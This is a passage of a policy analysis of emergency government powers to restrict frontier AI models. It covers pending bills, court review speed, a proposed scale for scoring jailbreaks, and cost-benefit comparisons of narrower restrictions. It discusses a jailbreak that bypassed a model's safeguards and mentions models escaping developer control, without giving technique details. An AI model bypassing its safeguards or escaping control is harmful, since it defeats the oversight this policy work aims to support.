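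Final orders have weaker limits. The Secretary can renew one for another 90 days by making a new finding based on the facts at that time, and the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. If nothing has changed, the same danger could justify each renewal. A developer can ask the Secretary to lift the restriction and must get an answer within 14 days, but the Secretary is also the official who imposed it.

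Under Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the expedited hearing, and the developer can then go to a federal court in Washington, DC. The summary gives no standard of proof for either stage. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material risk" that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition sets no numerical minimum for the probability of harm, so "material" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

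The definition takes some account of displacement, since help with a weapon counts only if it was "not otherwise publicly available". If a freely available Chinese model could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 did not meet the test.

The bill does less to make the Secretary consider users. The organizations that check large developers would have to compare a model's benefits with its risks, but the test for an emergency order doesn't include that comparison. Withdrawing the hypothetical chatbot would cost users $50 million a day, or $2.25 billion over a 45-day provisional order. If the danger is a single $1 billion attack, a full withdrawal for 45 days would do more harm than good even if the attack were otherwise certain. The bill lets the Secretary choose a narrower restriction, which would often avoid this problem.

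The July text would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a powerful model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might have stopped Commerce from issuing its June directive, although officials could have argued that they were acting on a different ground, their fear of foreign military intelligence services.

### Broader and narrower proposals

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and that models would have to meet federal safety standards. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. For much of that time, the Secretary could halt a model without the standards and test results the rest of the law is meant to provide. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*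 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process", but that phrase doesn't specify when a company would get a hearing.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would instead require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so nobody would have to prove an emergency to keep it off the market. This would avoid a rushed ex parte decision and keep users from losing a model they already rely on. But every harmless model would also have to wait for approval, and a danger found after release would still call for a fast order.

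The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle (slow down), suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary would decide when to use this power after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the same office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the question of whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure in such proposals. A provider that had never practiced a shutdown might discover during an emergency that a hospital or a power company depended on the system.

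Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only when the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would report such dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

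The objection is strongest for harms just below the dollar threshold. The government could not block a model that was certain to cause $900 million of damage next week, even if a replacement cost users almost nothing. But a short list of permitted reasons would protect companies from an official who claimed an emergency to punish them. Congress could keep the list and lower the threshold for brief, narrow restrictions.

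Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Current users would lose little during that wait, because it restricts what the company does internally. The wait would end automatically, and nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

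Axios reported that David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the June directive, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to hold back competitors. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but the waiting period is less open to this criticism because it would mostly delay the companies that already have the strongest models.

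### How quickly a court can act

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of how fast a court could review an AI restriction. After Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of Claude, the Secretary of Defense ordered his department on February 27, 2026, to label the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic sued on March 9 and asked for a temporary restraining order. Judge Rita Lin scheduled a conference for the next day and granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after the suit was filed. This was fast, since getting such an injunction in California usually takes more than three weeks, according to the Sacramento library's guide. But Lin suspended her order for seven days so that the government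 could appeal.

If Anthropic had sued over the Fable 5 directive on June 12 and the court had moved at the same speed, it would have ruled on June 29, one day before Commerce lifted the controls. With another seven-day delay, Anthropic would have gained nothing from winning. A court has to rule within days to correct an 18-day restriction.

The technical questions would also have been harder in June. Much of the March case depended on whether officials were retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, which a judge can assess from letters and speeches. Deciding whether a bypass unlocks dangerous hacking abilities requires tests. Anthropic would also have had fewer legal grounds for a challenge, because Congress exempted export controls from the law companies ordinarily use to contest agency decisions. That would have left mainly constitutional claims and the argument that Commerce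 had exceeded its powers.

More rulings can follow a fast one. Lin made her decision final on August 27 and struck down the designation. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled for the government in a parallel case. The government's appeal of Lin's ruling was still pending in October, seven months after the designation.

The two courts reviewed the evidence differently and disagreed about Anthropic's constitutional rights. In March, Lin found that the government had failed to prove that Anthropic's conduct made it a supply-chain risk. The appeals court asked only whether the Secretary had acted reasonably in concluding that Claude was one, which is easier for the government to show. Because a judge could uphold an order under one kind of review and strike it down under the other, a law on emergency AI orders should specify how closely judges may examine the government's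 evidence.

### Scoring a bypass

Besides a standard of proof, officials need a way to judge how serious a newly discovered flaw is. Anthropic proposed one after the June dispute and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, on four criteria. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the bypass Amazon found.

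| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the user gets beyond existing tools | Low on the tasks in the report, which weaker models could also do |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | Narrow, by Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn it into an attack | Low, since it took several manual steps |
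| Discoverability | How easily someone else could get hold of it | Uncertain, though Amazon's chief executive raised it two days after launch |

Capability gain is mostly the same thing as displacement. Breadth affects how much harm is possible, while the other two criteria affect how soon it could happen and how many people could cause it. With all four, an official could estimate H, the harm that a restriction would avert, instead of relying on a phrase like "unacceptable risk".

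The overall score depends on how the individual scores are combined, which Anthropic's June proposal doesn't specify. Suppose each of four criteria is scored from 0 to 10, and a bypass that anyone can use gets 10 for everything except capability gain, where it gets 0. This bypass gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, yet its average score is an alarming 7.5. Multiplying the scores would be better, because the result would be 0.

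The scale can't replace a standard of proof entirely, because someone has to decide how reliable each score is. Testers who tried a bypass only on easy tasks might report a low capability gain when the true figure was high. An official could require it to be more likely than not, or highly probable, that the score is right, just as a judge does with a claim of abuse. Disagreements over a score are still easier to settle than disagreements over an official's sense that a risk is unacceptable, because a rival laboratory can repeat the test.

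The companies drafting the scale sell the models that would be scored on it, and low scores keep those models online. A government laboratory or an outside evaluator should therefore assign the scores in serious cases. Discoverability scores also need frequent updates, because a technique known to only three researchers scores low until one of them posts it online.

### One function, one group or everyone

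There are usually options between doing nothing and switching a system off. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model only for certain people, uses or access channels. For example, an order could stop automated programs from connecting to a model while people continued to use it through a chat window.

Suppose again that the invented chatbot might cause $5 billion of harm over 18 days, and that a regulator can choose one of three measures. Each affected user loses $0.50 a day. The percentages are made up for illustration.

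| Measure | Users affected | Cost over 18 days | Harm averted if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one function | 3% | $27 million | $3 billion |
| Cut off users who have not verified their identity | 20% | $180 million | $4 billion |
| Withdraw the whole system | 100% | $900 million | $5 billion |

If full withdrawal were the only option, it would be worthwhile above an 18% chance of danger. Because narrower measures are available, the regulator should compare what each step up adds in cost and in harm averted. Blocking the function is worthwhile above about 1%. Cutting off unverified users instead costs another $153 million and averts another $1 billion in harm, so it is worthwhile above about 15%. Withdrawing the whole system costs a further $720 million to avert the final $1 billion, so it is the best choice only above 72%. A regulator who sees a 25% chance of danger should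 therefore cut off unverified users and let everyone else keep using the system.

The narrower measures work only if the provider can carry them out. In June, Anthropic could block a function but could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it responded to an order about one group by withdrawing access for everyone. To avoid this, a provider needs a way to sort its users in place before an emergency, though checking millions of identities creates privacy risks.

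When a disaster might happen within hours, a regulator may have to restrict the whole system at first and narrow the order as test results come in. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order that applies only while a specified safeguard is missing. Commerce could have barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 until its filter blocked Amazon's technique in 99% of attempts.
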